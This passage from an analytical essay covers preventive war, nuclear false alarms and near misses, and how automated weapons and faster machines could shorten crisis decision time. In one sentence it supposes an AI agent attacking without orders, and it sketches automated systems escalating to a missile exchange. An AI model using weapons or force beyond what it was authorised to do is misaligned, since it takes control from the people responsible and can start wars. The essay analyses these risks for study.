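This last step is unreliable, since a weak state can attack out of ambition and a strong one out of fear. The databases also produce some odd results. The 15 clear cases include Italy's 1911 attack on the Ottoman Empire, a grab for Libya, because the compilers listed Turkey as the revisionist. They also include the American war in Vietnam. Lindley kept such entries, reasoning that errors in the other direction may offset them. Judging motives directly gives a different picture of American behaviour. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) names the invasion of Grenada in 1983 as the only time in the 60 years before 2003 that the United States used large-scale force against a future threat without first suffering an attack.

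Lindley's 29 per cent is not simply Reiter's figure with preventive wars added, because only one of Reiter's three preemptive wars, that of 1967, is among Lindley's 15. The databases name Austria-Hungary as both the revisionist and the first attacker in 1914, so Lindley's rules class the First World War as ordinary aggression. He also counts each war once, by how it began. He therefore treats China's intervention as part of a Korean War that North Korea started, and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as part of a world war that Germany started in 1939.

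Preventive motives seem to be far more common than preemptive ones. In *Preventive War* (2011), Levy defines prevention narrowly, as a response to shifts in military power, but still finds that historians have traced such reasoning in many wars over nearly three thousand years. Betts calls preemption extremely rare and preventive wars common, because most governments that attack without an immediate provocation believe they are forestalling something. Yet Levy can think of no war caused by the preventive motive alone. The number of wars counted as preventive therefore depends on how large a part a researcher requires the motive to have played.

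Some cases may also be missing because people prefer to forget them. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, suggests that scholars dislike admitting that dictators feared their neighbours or that democracies planned to start wars. The report also suggests that leaders may see little difference between preemption and prevention. A leader who watches a rival rearm in breach of a treaty may feel that the attack has already begun.

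### July 1914

Unlike the counts, case histories can show what the leaders believed, what else they could have done, and who gave the order. The most disputed case is the First World War, which began five weeks after an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne.

Levy writes that German military leaders were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come. But they feared that by 1917, when Russia would have finished reforming its army and modernising its railways, they might lose a war against Russia and France together. Levy agrees with the historian Fritz Fischer that Germany's leaders wanted war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, which would help shift the blame.

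Leaders had alternatives to war for most of July 1914. Serbia accepted most of Austria-Hungary's demands, Britain proposed a conference, and Kaiser Wilhelm II suggested that Austrian troops halt in Belgrade and negotiate from there. Emperor Franz Joseph nevertheless declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Tsar Nicholas II ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. On 1 August, the Kaiser ordered Germany's mobilisation and Germany declared war on Russia.

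Historians agree on who gave these orders but disagree on how much freedom those rulers had. A. J. P. Taylor argued that railway timetables had left them no choice. In Betts's milder version, every great power relied on mobilising fast and attacking, so once one began, the others had to follow or risk a first strike against themselves or their allies. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spreads the responsibility among the governments and portrays leaders who calculated constantly but could not foresee the catastrophe.

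The last days of the crisis give the timetable argument some support. The tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and approved it again the next day when his advisers insisted that delay was dangerous. On 1 August the Kaiser, wrongly believing that Britain might keep France out of the war, wanted to send the whole army east. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise such a change. The Kaiser still held back the advance into Luxembourg for several hours. The plans ruled out some options and made waiting look dangerous, but a ruler who wanted to stop could still do so.

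Whether Germany went to war preemptively in 1914 depends on whether its leaders mainly feared the mobilisation already under way or the army Russia would have by 1917. Fischer's evidence supports the longer-term fear, and so does Fearon's observation that the leaders of 1914 did not think an attack was bound to come even if the diplomats reached an agreement. Betts adds that they hoped for a short and successful war, which made acting on either fear seem less dangerous than it was.

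### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders had a reason to strike early even if they did not expect an American attack soon. In July 1941 their troops occupied southern Indochina, and the United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, which in practice cut off oil sales. The Japanese navy then relied on its oil reserves while American shipyards built a fleet that Japan could not match. Levy summarises the political scientist Dale Copeland's view that fear of decline drove Japan into a desperate war, which its leaders saw as the lesser of two evils.

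Japan's leaders had an alternative to war, though they hated it. They could agree to withdraw from Indochina and from China, where Japan had been fighting since 1937, as the United States wanted. Talks continued in Washington through November 1941, and the carriers that sailed for Hawaii on 26 November had orders to turn back if the diplomats reached an agreement. General Hideki Tojo's government made the final decision for war on 1 December at a conference before Emperor Hirohito, who approved it.

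The attack therefore fits the definition of a shortcut, and its motive was preventive. Peace would have meant withdrawal, the loss L, which looked so bad to Japan's leaders that they hardly considered the probability of an American attack. American assurances of peaceful intent would have helped little, because even a peaceful United States would have outgrown Japan and could still have withheld oil.

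Levy treats Japan as an exception to the rule that weaker states rarely wage preventive war on stronger ones whose lead is growing. He links Japan's decision to psychological evidence that people accept more risk when every option looks like a loss. Weak attackers may be less exceptional than he thinks, since the attackers in Lindley's 15 clear cases had slightly less than half of the two sides' combined strength. They won 47 per cent of their wars, while revisionists that attacked status quo powers won 66 per cent.

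### Israel in 1967

Israel's attack in June 1967 is the only preemptive war that Betts finds was clearly right to fight. In May, Egypt had moved troops into the Sinai peninsula, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers there and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Betts writes that these moves, together with Arab leaders' public threats, made the evidence of a coming attack "as good as such evidence ever gets".

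Israel also had two reasons not to wait for an attack. Its territory was so narrow that an Arab offensive could have cut it into pieces. And to match the Arab armies it had to call up its reserves, which took so many workers out of the economy that it could not keep them mobilised for long. This second reason would have applied even if Egypt had done nothing more.

Israel's cabinet at first split evenly over going to war, and on 28 May it put off the decision while the United States tried to assemble an international naval force to reopen the Strait of Tiran. Egypt's vice-president was due in Washington on 7 June. But Levi Eshkol's cabinet voted for war on 4 June, and the air force struck Egypt's airfields the next morning.

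Menachem Begin, who had sat in that cabinet, said in 1982 that the presence of Egyptian troops in Sinai had not proved that President Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him. His remark suggests that the cabinet's members knew they were making a choice, though it does not show that they felt no fear in 1967. The two databases list different initiators for this war because they use different criteria. Correlates of War lists Israel, based on the first attack in strength, while Militarized Interstate Disputes lists Syria, based on the first threat, display or use of force.

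Betts thinks the 1967 crisis was partly the result of an earlier preventive attack, by Israel, Britain and France on Egypt in 1956. Levy traces Israel's motive to a large sale of Czech arms to Egypt the year before and a belief that another war was coming anyway. Israel soon had to withdraw from Sinai, and Betts thinks the attack mainly embittered Egypt and encouraged its actions in 1967.

### The United States and Iran in 2026

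Public accounts of the American decision to attack Iran rely largely on unnamed officials, and documents may later correct them. The fullest, by New York Times reporters, is the Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026). On 11 February, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told President Trump at the White House that inaction was riskier than action. He argued that Iran would use the time to build more missiles and put its nuclear programme out of reach, so an attack would only become harder and more dangerous. According to Ynetnews' *How Trump decided to strike Iran*, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued that confrontation was inevitable and should come sooner rather than later. Both arguments were preventive because they were based on how strong Iran would become.

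Trump also heard the case against war. American intelligence officials thought an attack could kill Iran's leaders and cripple its forces, but considered Netanyahu's predictions of an uprising and a new government detached from reality. General Dan Caine, chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, warned that a major campaign would drain weapons stocks and that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz. Tulsi Gabbard, then the intelligence chief, told Trump that killing the supreme leader could produce a harder-line government more willing to seek nuclear weapons, according to Ynetnews' *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Vice-President JD Vance said openly that the war was a bad idea.

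American envoys were still negotiating with Iran. They had held three rounds of talks in Oman and Switzerland and offered free nuclear fuel for the life of Iran's programme, but Iran refused the offer. The envoys told Trump they could probably negotiate something, but that it would take months. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, doubted that Iran would agree to a deal but preferred continued pressure to a full-scale war.

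The preventive argument concerned Iran's strength over years, so it does not explain why the attack came on 28 February. Gulf News' *How Trump went to war with Iran* recounts that six weeks earlier Netanyahu had asked Trump to hold off until Israel had stronger missile defences. He was therefore willing to delay when it improved the attackers' position. The decision was hurried in late February by intelligence that the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, would meet other senior officials above ground in daylight, an opportunity that would last only days.

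It is uncertain whether this was a shortcut in the strict sense. If Trump would have accepted a deal in February, he attacked while he still had another way to end the crisis. But several advisers told the reporters that he had effectively made up his mind weeks before, and the talks gave his forces extra time to move into position. If they are right, the case resembles the wars that governments decide on first and justify afterwards.

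In either case, no malfunction or runaway alert started the fighting. Trump gave the order after more than two weeks of discussion, apparently expecting Iran to give in before it could close the strait. He was encouraged by Iran's mild response to American bombing in June 2025 and by the raid that captured Venezuela's president in January. He said the war would be over within six weeks. He announced a two-week ceasefire in April (The Indian Express, *How Trump pushed the US into Israel's bid for 'regime change'*, 2026), but by July the United States was striking Iran again and blockading its ports (Axios, *Trump held Situation Room meeting on massive new Iran strikes*, 2026). By late August the war was still under way and had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members.

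Leaders who start wars have often been too optimistic. Lindley and a colleague found that states that started wars won 73 per cent of them in the nineteenth century but only 33 per cent after 1945. If, as they assume, nobody starts a war expecting to fail, miscalculation has become more common. But some attackers that did not win may have secured a useful compromise, so the fall in victories may overstate the rise in miscalculation.

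### Attacks on suspected weapons programmes

A rival that acquires nuclear weapons gains a great deal of power in a single step. Levy thinks limited shifts of power are most likely to provoke a preventive attack when they cross a threshold of this kind. But the attack may be a single air raid that does not lead to war. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and neither country went to war in response. Lists of major wars leave out such raids because too few people die in them, so they understate how often leaders choose to strike early.

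A leader considering a raid has to judge how the target will respond, how much the raid will destroy and how soon the target can rebuild. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq was already at war with Iran and poorly placed to open another front. After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, it did not officially acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's government not to retaliate.

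The success of the Osirak raid is less certain than its reputation suggests. A state with a reactor still needs a plant to extract plutonium or enrich uranium before it can build a bomb. Betts points out that Iraq may not have been close to having either kind of plant in 1981, but had developed an enrichment capability within a decade. He cannot tell whether the raid slowed Iraq's programme or spurred it on. Other states later learned from the raid, and the RAND study predicts that no country will again leave such a programme so easy to hit.

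The RAND study concludes that ending a weapons programme for good will generally require an attacker to replace the government that wanted the weapons as well as destroy the facilities. The United States attempted this in Iraq in 2003. President George W. Bush ordered the invasion while United Nations inspectors were still working there and asking for more time, so he could have let the inspections continue. After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

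The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how much a preventive attack depends on intelligence about threats that do not yet exist. *Historical Trends on Preemption* observes that an attack that heads off a threat may also destroy the evidence of it, so a government that was wrong may never find out. Occupying Iraq allowed the Americans to check their intelligence, which an air raid would not have done.

Betts argues that deterrence was a workable alternative to striking early. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States warned Saddam Hussein of dire consequences if he used weapons of mass destruction, and he did not use them despite a humiliating defeat. This is good evidence that threats can restrain the use of chemical weapons, but weaker evidence about what a nuclear-armed Iraq might have demanded from its neighbours in peacetime. Fear of such demands is behind most preventive attacks.

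In all three cases the target had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. According to the RAND study, an attacker facing a nuclear-armed state would need to be able to destroy all of that state's nuclear weapons, except in the most desperate circumstances. American leaders debated attacking the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean nuclear programmes in their early stages but did not do so.

### How often tension ends in war

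The Militarized Interstate Disputes database lists about 2,300 cases since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. Lindley's 79 major wars are equal to about 3 per cent of that number, and the wars he considers clearly or possibly preemptive or preventive to about 1 per cent.

These figures understate the danger of a real crisis, because the database counts a dispute even if it involved only a single threat or troop movement, and many of these disputes can't have seemed likely to lead to war. Even so, most crises probably ended without war. If each war grew out of one crisis, most crises could have ended in war only if fewer than about 160 of the 2,300 disputes were crises, which is hard to believe of a period that includes all of the Cold War.

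High tension does not usually lead to war, but it may still make war more likely. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare crises by how tense they were and how fast they moved, but Lindley found no database with usable information on the timing of escalation. The four case histories cannot show whether tension makes war more likely either, because all four ended in war.

In other crises, leaders heard the same arguments and held back. France and Britain did not attack when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, although Germany was still weak. Levy's research with Norrin Ripsman suggests that British leaders expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. Scott Silverstone stresses their fear that even a successful attack would leave an unstable peace. In the early 1950s the US navy secretary, among others, called for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, and in the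 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. Stalin died in 1953 and China became a tacit American ally in the 1970s, so both dangers shrank without an attack.

Waiting turned out badly in 1936, and Betts calls the Rhineland the best example imaginable of a preventive war that somebody should have fought. He adds that nobody at the time thought another world war was inevitable. Leaders deciding whether to strike early are usually in that position, and they have to weigh the certain harm of a war now against a later war that may never come.

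Domestic politics can also favour waiting. Levy notes that a leader who starts a war bears the political consequences, while the harm from delay often falls on a successor. This pressure should be stronger in democracies, although it did not stop the United States from going to war in 2003 and 2026.

There is better evidence that leaders order wars than that tension causes them, but it comes from case histories. Lindley's figures cannot show whether leaders ordered a war, because the databases list an initiator for every war and would list one even for a war that began by accident. In the case histories, rulers or cabinets decided to go to war in 1914, 1941, 1967 and 2026. Each time they had days or weeks to think, and they knew of alternatives but disliked them.

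None of those attackers struck a country with nuclear weapons. The nearest case is the Korean War, in which China, then without nuclear weapons, attacked the forces of a state that had them. The record is therefore thinnest for crises between two nuclear powers, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Leaders in those crises have had the most reason to fear a first strike, but so far none has ordered one.

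## What false alarms and military accidents have led to

Nuclear forces and warning systems have often gone wrong, in crises and in quieter times. Computers have reported attacks that were not happening, bombers have crashed with hydrogen bombs on board, and officers have opened fire without permission. None of these errors led to war. Scholars disagree about whether this is because accidents rarely cause wars or because the nuclear powers have been lucky.

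### Whether wars begin by accident

Sceptics of accidental war draw on the history of war in general. In his CNAS article on accidental war, Erik Lin-Greenberg calls truly inadvertent wars "rare". Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, questions whether a war can begin that way at all. He points out that theories of deterrence and bargaining rely on the possibility, even though modern research has found deliberate choices behind its best-known example, the First World War. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) think that if belief in accidental war makes Taiwan and the United States too afraid of incidents, they may look weak and make a deliberate Chinese attack more likely.

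In *History Teaches*, the historian Trachtenberg treats war as the outcome of a political process that may take years. If he is right, most incidents do little to cause war, as was the case with the first shot at Lexington. He also doubts that the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" that Schelling modelled was ever a major problem in international politics. Strategists who worried about it relied on a reading of July 1914 that he thinks the evidence does not support.

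Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Van Evera (2018), in *The Anglo-French Seven Years' War, 1756-1763*, calls a war inadvertent if the actors did not expect or want their actions to cause it. A war can meet this definition even if governments ordered every step.

The opposing case concerns nuclear forces in particular. Its main texts are two books from 1993, Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* and *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer. The political scientist Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, explains that Sagan compared high reliability theory, which holds that careful organisations can keep dangerous technology under control, with normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Sagan found strong evidence for both but favoured normal accident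 theory, because the organisations he studied resisted learning from their mistakes.

Sagan and Blair argue that the safeguards against accidental war are weaker than governments believe. Neither claims to have found an accidental war, and a list of past wars cannot refute their argument. A better test is to examine what stopped individual errors.

### The Cuban missile crisis

The crisis began on 16 October 1962, when President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. At first he wanted to bomb them. The State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16*, describes him as certain that the United States should at least destroy all the known missiles. According to the JFK Library (1996), the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, agreed that afternoon that an attack should hit every significant military target in Cuba.

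During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy's advisers reached a consensus for a naval blockade on the night of 18 October 1962, but it fell apart the next day. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* states that almost all of them recommended air strikes, which is too strong for the whole week. Kennedy chose the blockade but kept the air strike plan ready. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) show that he was still reviewing an air attack on 21 October, and that the first troops could land within seven days of it. His generals could not promise to destroy every missile. A week later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

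An air strike in the first days would have been a shortcut to war, because Kennedy had not yet tried a blockade or a bargain. It might also have escalated in ways he did not foresee. At a conference in Havana in 1992, McNamara learned that about 40,000 Soviet troops had been in Cuba, not the 10,000 the Americans had assumed, and that they already had short-range nuclear weapons. The plans he had helped to prepare had therefore rested on a serious error. Katzenstein writes that the local Soviet commander controlled these weapons for several days, though historians dispute whether he could have fired them without Moscow's permission. McNamara put the chance that an invasion would have started a nuclear war at 99 per cent, a more exact figure than anyone could justify.

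On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without asking Moscow. This was accidental escalation, because Khrushchev had not intended it. An AI agent that attacked without orders would raise the same problem. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that the United States would answer such an attack by bombing a missile site. Kennedy chose to wait, and the crisis ended the next day.

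At about the same time, another U-2 strayed over Siberia while collecting samples from Soviet nuclear tests. Soviet fighters were about to intercept it when it turned back.

The Soviet submarine B-59 was a more dangerous case, because its captain might have used a nuclear weapon before any leader knew of the problem. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, gives the fullest account. B-59 ran on diesel and carried one nuclear torpedo, and on the night of 27 October it had to surface to recharge its batteries. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their cannon, and destroyers cut across its path. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, so he called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo.

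A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was still on the conning tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down. Nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Accounts of this incident conflict. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, places Savitsky's outburst before the submarine surfaced. In his account, quoted in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the deputy political officer. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a press report on Orlov's story, adds that Arkhipov objected that the hull had not been ruptured, which was the condition for firing.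 But neither Orlov nor the other officers who later described the exchange on the conning tower witnessed it. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account, in 1997, he avoided discussing the torpedo or his own part. Savitsky probably considered using the weapon, but how close he came is unclear.

Sagan's research uncovered other errors from the same week. On 25 October a sentry at an air base near Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm for sabotage. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, signalling that nuclear war had started. Pilots were heading down the runway when an officer drove out to stop them.

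On 28 October radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to explode near Tampa, Florida. Someone had loaded a test tape simulating such a launch just as a real satellite came over the horizon. The centre that would normally have told the operators about the satellite was busy watching for a Soviet missile test. The error became clear when no explosion occurred, which would have been too late to respond before a real missile landed.

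### False warnings outside a crisis

Early-warning staff had more opportunity to check alarms in quieter times. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes how the American system worked. When one sensor reported a possible attack, officers held a conference to examine the data. If a different kind of sensor seemed to confirm the report, they held a higher-level conference to assess the threat. They would bring in the president only if they then had high confidence in the warning, and the president would decide whether to launch.

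From 1977 to 1983, 999 alarms reached the first level, with between 43 and 255 each year. Six reached the second level, and none reached the president. The American military has not published these counts since the mid-1980s.

In one of the most serious false alarms, on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers checked the data coming directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

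On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made warning screens show random numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors, as in 1979, showed no missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later. In both years the fault was in the computers that handled the warnings, so officers could find it by checking the sensors.

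On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on cloud tops for missile launches, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*. The Soviet Union had rushed the system into service only months earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw five missiles on his screen and could not see why the United States would begin a nuclear war with so few. His technicians also found nothing on radar. He reported a false alarm, though he later called his judgement a "50–50" guess.

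Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, although popular accounts often credit him with preventing a nuclear war single-handedly. Barrett and colleagues rank the incident with the American alarms that reached the second level. Brookings suggests that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the day might have recommended retaliation. That is possible, but a program could use the absence of missiles on radar as evidence just as well as a person could.

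The only alarm known to have reached a national leader came on 25 January 1995. Russian radar operators detected a rocket that looked as if it might be a missile from an American submarine, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to order a nuclear launch. The rocket had been launched from Norway and was carrying scientific instruments. The Norwegians had announced the flight in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Yeltsin did not order a launch. Russia and the United States were on fairly good terms, so he had little other reason to expect an attack.

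### Able Archer

Armed forces can also misread what their rivals are doing. In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which its forces practised the steps towards using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already bad. Two months earlier a Soviet pilot had shot down a Korean airliner, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

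Brookings recounts that Soviet intelligence saw NATO load dummy warheads onto aircraft but could not tell they were dummies. Soviet commanders then prepared real nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, saw these preparations and advised his superiors not to raise the alert level of their own forces. If they had raised it, each side would have seen the other preparing real weapons.

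Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. A secret 1990 review for the American president concluded that Soviet leaders might really have feared an attack. The historian Simon Miles argues that they did not expect one and that later writers have exaggerated the scare. If Miles is right, Perroots's restraint was sensible but did not prevent a war.

### Bombs and missiles that went astray

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. One began its detonation sequence. Three of its safety mechanisms failed, but a low-voltage switch stopped the fourth and last step. Katzenstein sees this as possible support for high reliability theory, since the bomb did not explode. But the same type of switch failed more than twenty times over the next twenty years.

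Another B-52 caught fire in January 1968 and crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Thule had one of the radars used to detect Soviet missiles, so a nuclear explosion there could have looked like the start of an attack.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew more than 100 kilometres into the country, damaged property and killed nobody. India said nothing for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. An inquiry later found that officers had departed from procedure, and the air force dismissed three of them. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate.

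Pakistan could risk waiting because India and Pakistan were observing a ceasefire in Kashmir, and one missile that hit nothing important did not look like the start of a war. In May 2025, the two countries were bombing each other's bases. If India had fired a missile by accident that week, Pakistan would have found it much harder to tell it from a deliberate attack or to believe an apology.

### What 77 years without nuclear war prove

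There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. This is weaker evidence that deterrence and safeguards work than it seems, although people often cite it.

Let p be the chance of a nuclear war in any one year. If p stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of 77 years without one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 77 times. The usual statistical test rejects a value of p if it would make such a long peace less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value that survives the test is therefore the solution of

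(1 − p)⁷⁷ = 0.05

which gives p = 0.038, or about 4 per cent a year. Barrett and colleagues use the same method on the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and get 8 per cent.

The 4 per cent figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. The true chance could be far lower, but the record does little to show how much lower. At 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. If the chance were 4 per cent a year and stayed at that level, the chance of nuclear war over the next decade would be about one in three.

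Neither assumption behind the calculation is realistic. The danger in October 1962 was surely much greater than in a typical month of the 1990s. If nearly all the danger comes from crises, what matters is how many crises the world has survived. Barrett and colleagues treat three as a high count of serious crises between Washington and Moscow in 50 years. With three crises, the same test could not rule out a chance of nuclear war as high as 63 per cent in each. The calculation also covers nuclear war of every kind, so it cannot show whether deliberate attack or accident is the greater danger.

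Survivorship bias further weakens the record as evidence. If a large nuclear war in 1962 or 1983 had killed most of humanity, few people would be left to study the record, so those who can study it will nearly always find that no such war has happened, whether the danger was large or small. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about how much to correct for this. The problem is smaller for a limited nuclear war, which most people would survive and remember, so the absence of one is better evidence that limited nuclear wars are unlikely.

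Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear weapons in response to a false warning by multiplying the estimated chances of each step leading to a launch. Their mean estimate was 2 per cent a year and their median 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. The range is wide because nobody has good data on the last step, a leader's decision to launch. Barrett and colleagues also had to assume that Soviet and Russian warning systems behaved like American ones, and that alarm rates had not changed much since 1983.

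Near misses can be read as evidence that safeguards work or that luck prevented disaster. The 999 American alarms that never reached a president suggest that the checks worked. Goldsboro, where the last safeguard held after three had failed, looks more like luck, as does the Soviet submarine B-59, where a blocked stairway gave Arkhipov time to step in. Secrecy also distorts the count of near misses, since Soviet submariners kept the B-59 story from the public for decades.

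### How tension turns an error into an attack

When an early-warning system sounds an alarm, officers have to judge how likely it is that an attack is under way. That probability depends on both the sensor's reliability and how likely an attack was before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior. Bayes' theorem shows how to combine the prior with new evidence.

Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without one. Suppose also that in calm times the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 such days there would be, on average, one real attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm in calm times therefore means about a 1 per cent chance of attack.

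Now suppose that a crisis has raised the prior to 1 in 100. Over 100,000 days like that there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 990. It would also give 99 false alarms. An alarm now means a 91 per cent chance of attack, since 990 of the 1,089 alarms would be real. The general formula, with q as the prior, is

chance of attack after an alarm = 0.99q / (0.99q + 0.001(1 − q))

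A second sensor can change the result. The last column below assumes that an equally accurate second sensor has detected nothing, and that its errors are independent of the first sensor's.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | After one alarm, if a second sensor detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 52% |

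A leader whose F/S threshold is 90 per cent would dismiss the alarm in calm times but might deliberately launch after the same alarm in a crisis. The leader would be reasoning correctly from the evidence, even if a faulty chip had caused the alarm. If a second sensor detected nothing, the chance of attack would fall back to 9 per cent and the leader would wait.

American procedure in the Cold War made that second check less likely in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's finding that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning general evidence that an attack might be coming. Positive reports from any two gave high confidence. In calm times, a satellite and a radar had to agree, but in a crisis the tension itself could count as one of the two, so a single false alarm might be enough. NORAD also planned to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor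 during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

A crisis does make attack more likely, so it is reasonable to count intelligence as evidence. But a rule that gives it as much weight as a radar report lets fear replace an independent check. Officers also need to know that the sensors are independent. In November 1979 several command posts showed the same attack, but their agreement did not confirm it because they were receiving the same false data.

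Errors may also become more common in a crisis, because crews work longer hours and commanders move equipment to new tasks. This is how the New Jersey radar operators lost their usual notice of passing satellites. If the false-alarm rate in the example rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the chance that an alarm meant a real attack would fall from 91 to 50 per cent. A leader who did not know that the rate had risen would be much too confident that the alarm was real.

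A secure second-strike capability also protects against this danger. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* made this case in 1960, calling for forces that would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights flashed.

The prior of 1 in 100 is the least well supported number in the example. Trachtenberg's doubts about the fear of surprise attack suggest that even in a crisis leaders may think such an attack much less likely than that. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, an alarm would mean only a 9 per cent chance of attack. Kennedy and Khrushchev both came to fear a war that neither wanted, but that is different from expecting the other to launch a surprise attack that day.

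Crises are also short, so a serious false alarm will seldom occur during one. Under Barrett and colleagues' assumptions, the United States and Russia are in a crisis less than 0.2 per cent of the time, yet crises account for about half of the estimated risk. That share depends heavily on how a leader would respond to a convincing false alarm in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues know of no such case, so their model treats every probability of launch from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely.

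## How faster machines change the time leaders have

Officers ended the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking the sensors, which took a few minutes. People often use "machine speed" to describe several ways AI could change the time available in a crisis. Some would shorten a leader's time to decide. Automated weapons and defences on opposite sides could respond to each other before anyone intervenes, and missiles could arrive with less warning. But staff could also finish their analysis and planning sooner, which might leave leaders more time to think.

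### Machines that respond to each other

Writers on military AI took the idea of a "flash war" from the stock market. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Paul Scharre, who also co-wrote the 2019 study of automation and nuclear weapons, argues that armed forces automate because the side that reacts faster has an advantage, and that accidents could then make a conflict spiral out of control. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he adds that rivals may have to automate too, even if they distrust the machines. He quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if a competitor's machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Nobody can test one side's machines against the other's in advance, so they may first interact in a crisis.

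Suppose A's patrol boats automatically jam any drone that comes within five kilometres. B's drones treat jamming as the start of an attack and fire at its source, and A's boats fire at anything that fires at them. Each rule looks defensive, but if one of B's drones drifted off course, the rules together could lead to an exchange of missiles within seconds.

Something similar happened in the stock market on 6 May 2010. American share prices were already falling, partly because of worries about Greek debt, when an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves. This raised the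 trading volume, and so raised the number of contracts the program aimed to sell each minute.

The regulators' report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), found that the program sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling rapidly. Longer-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The Dow Jones share index lost about 600 points in five minutes. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the Chicago exchange that handled the contracts, described a final drop of 12.75 points in about half a second. The exchange's computers then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the market regained most of the 600 points within about 20 minutes.

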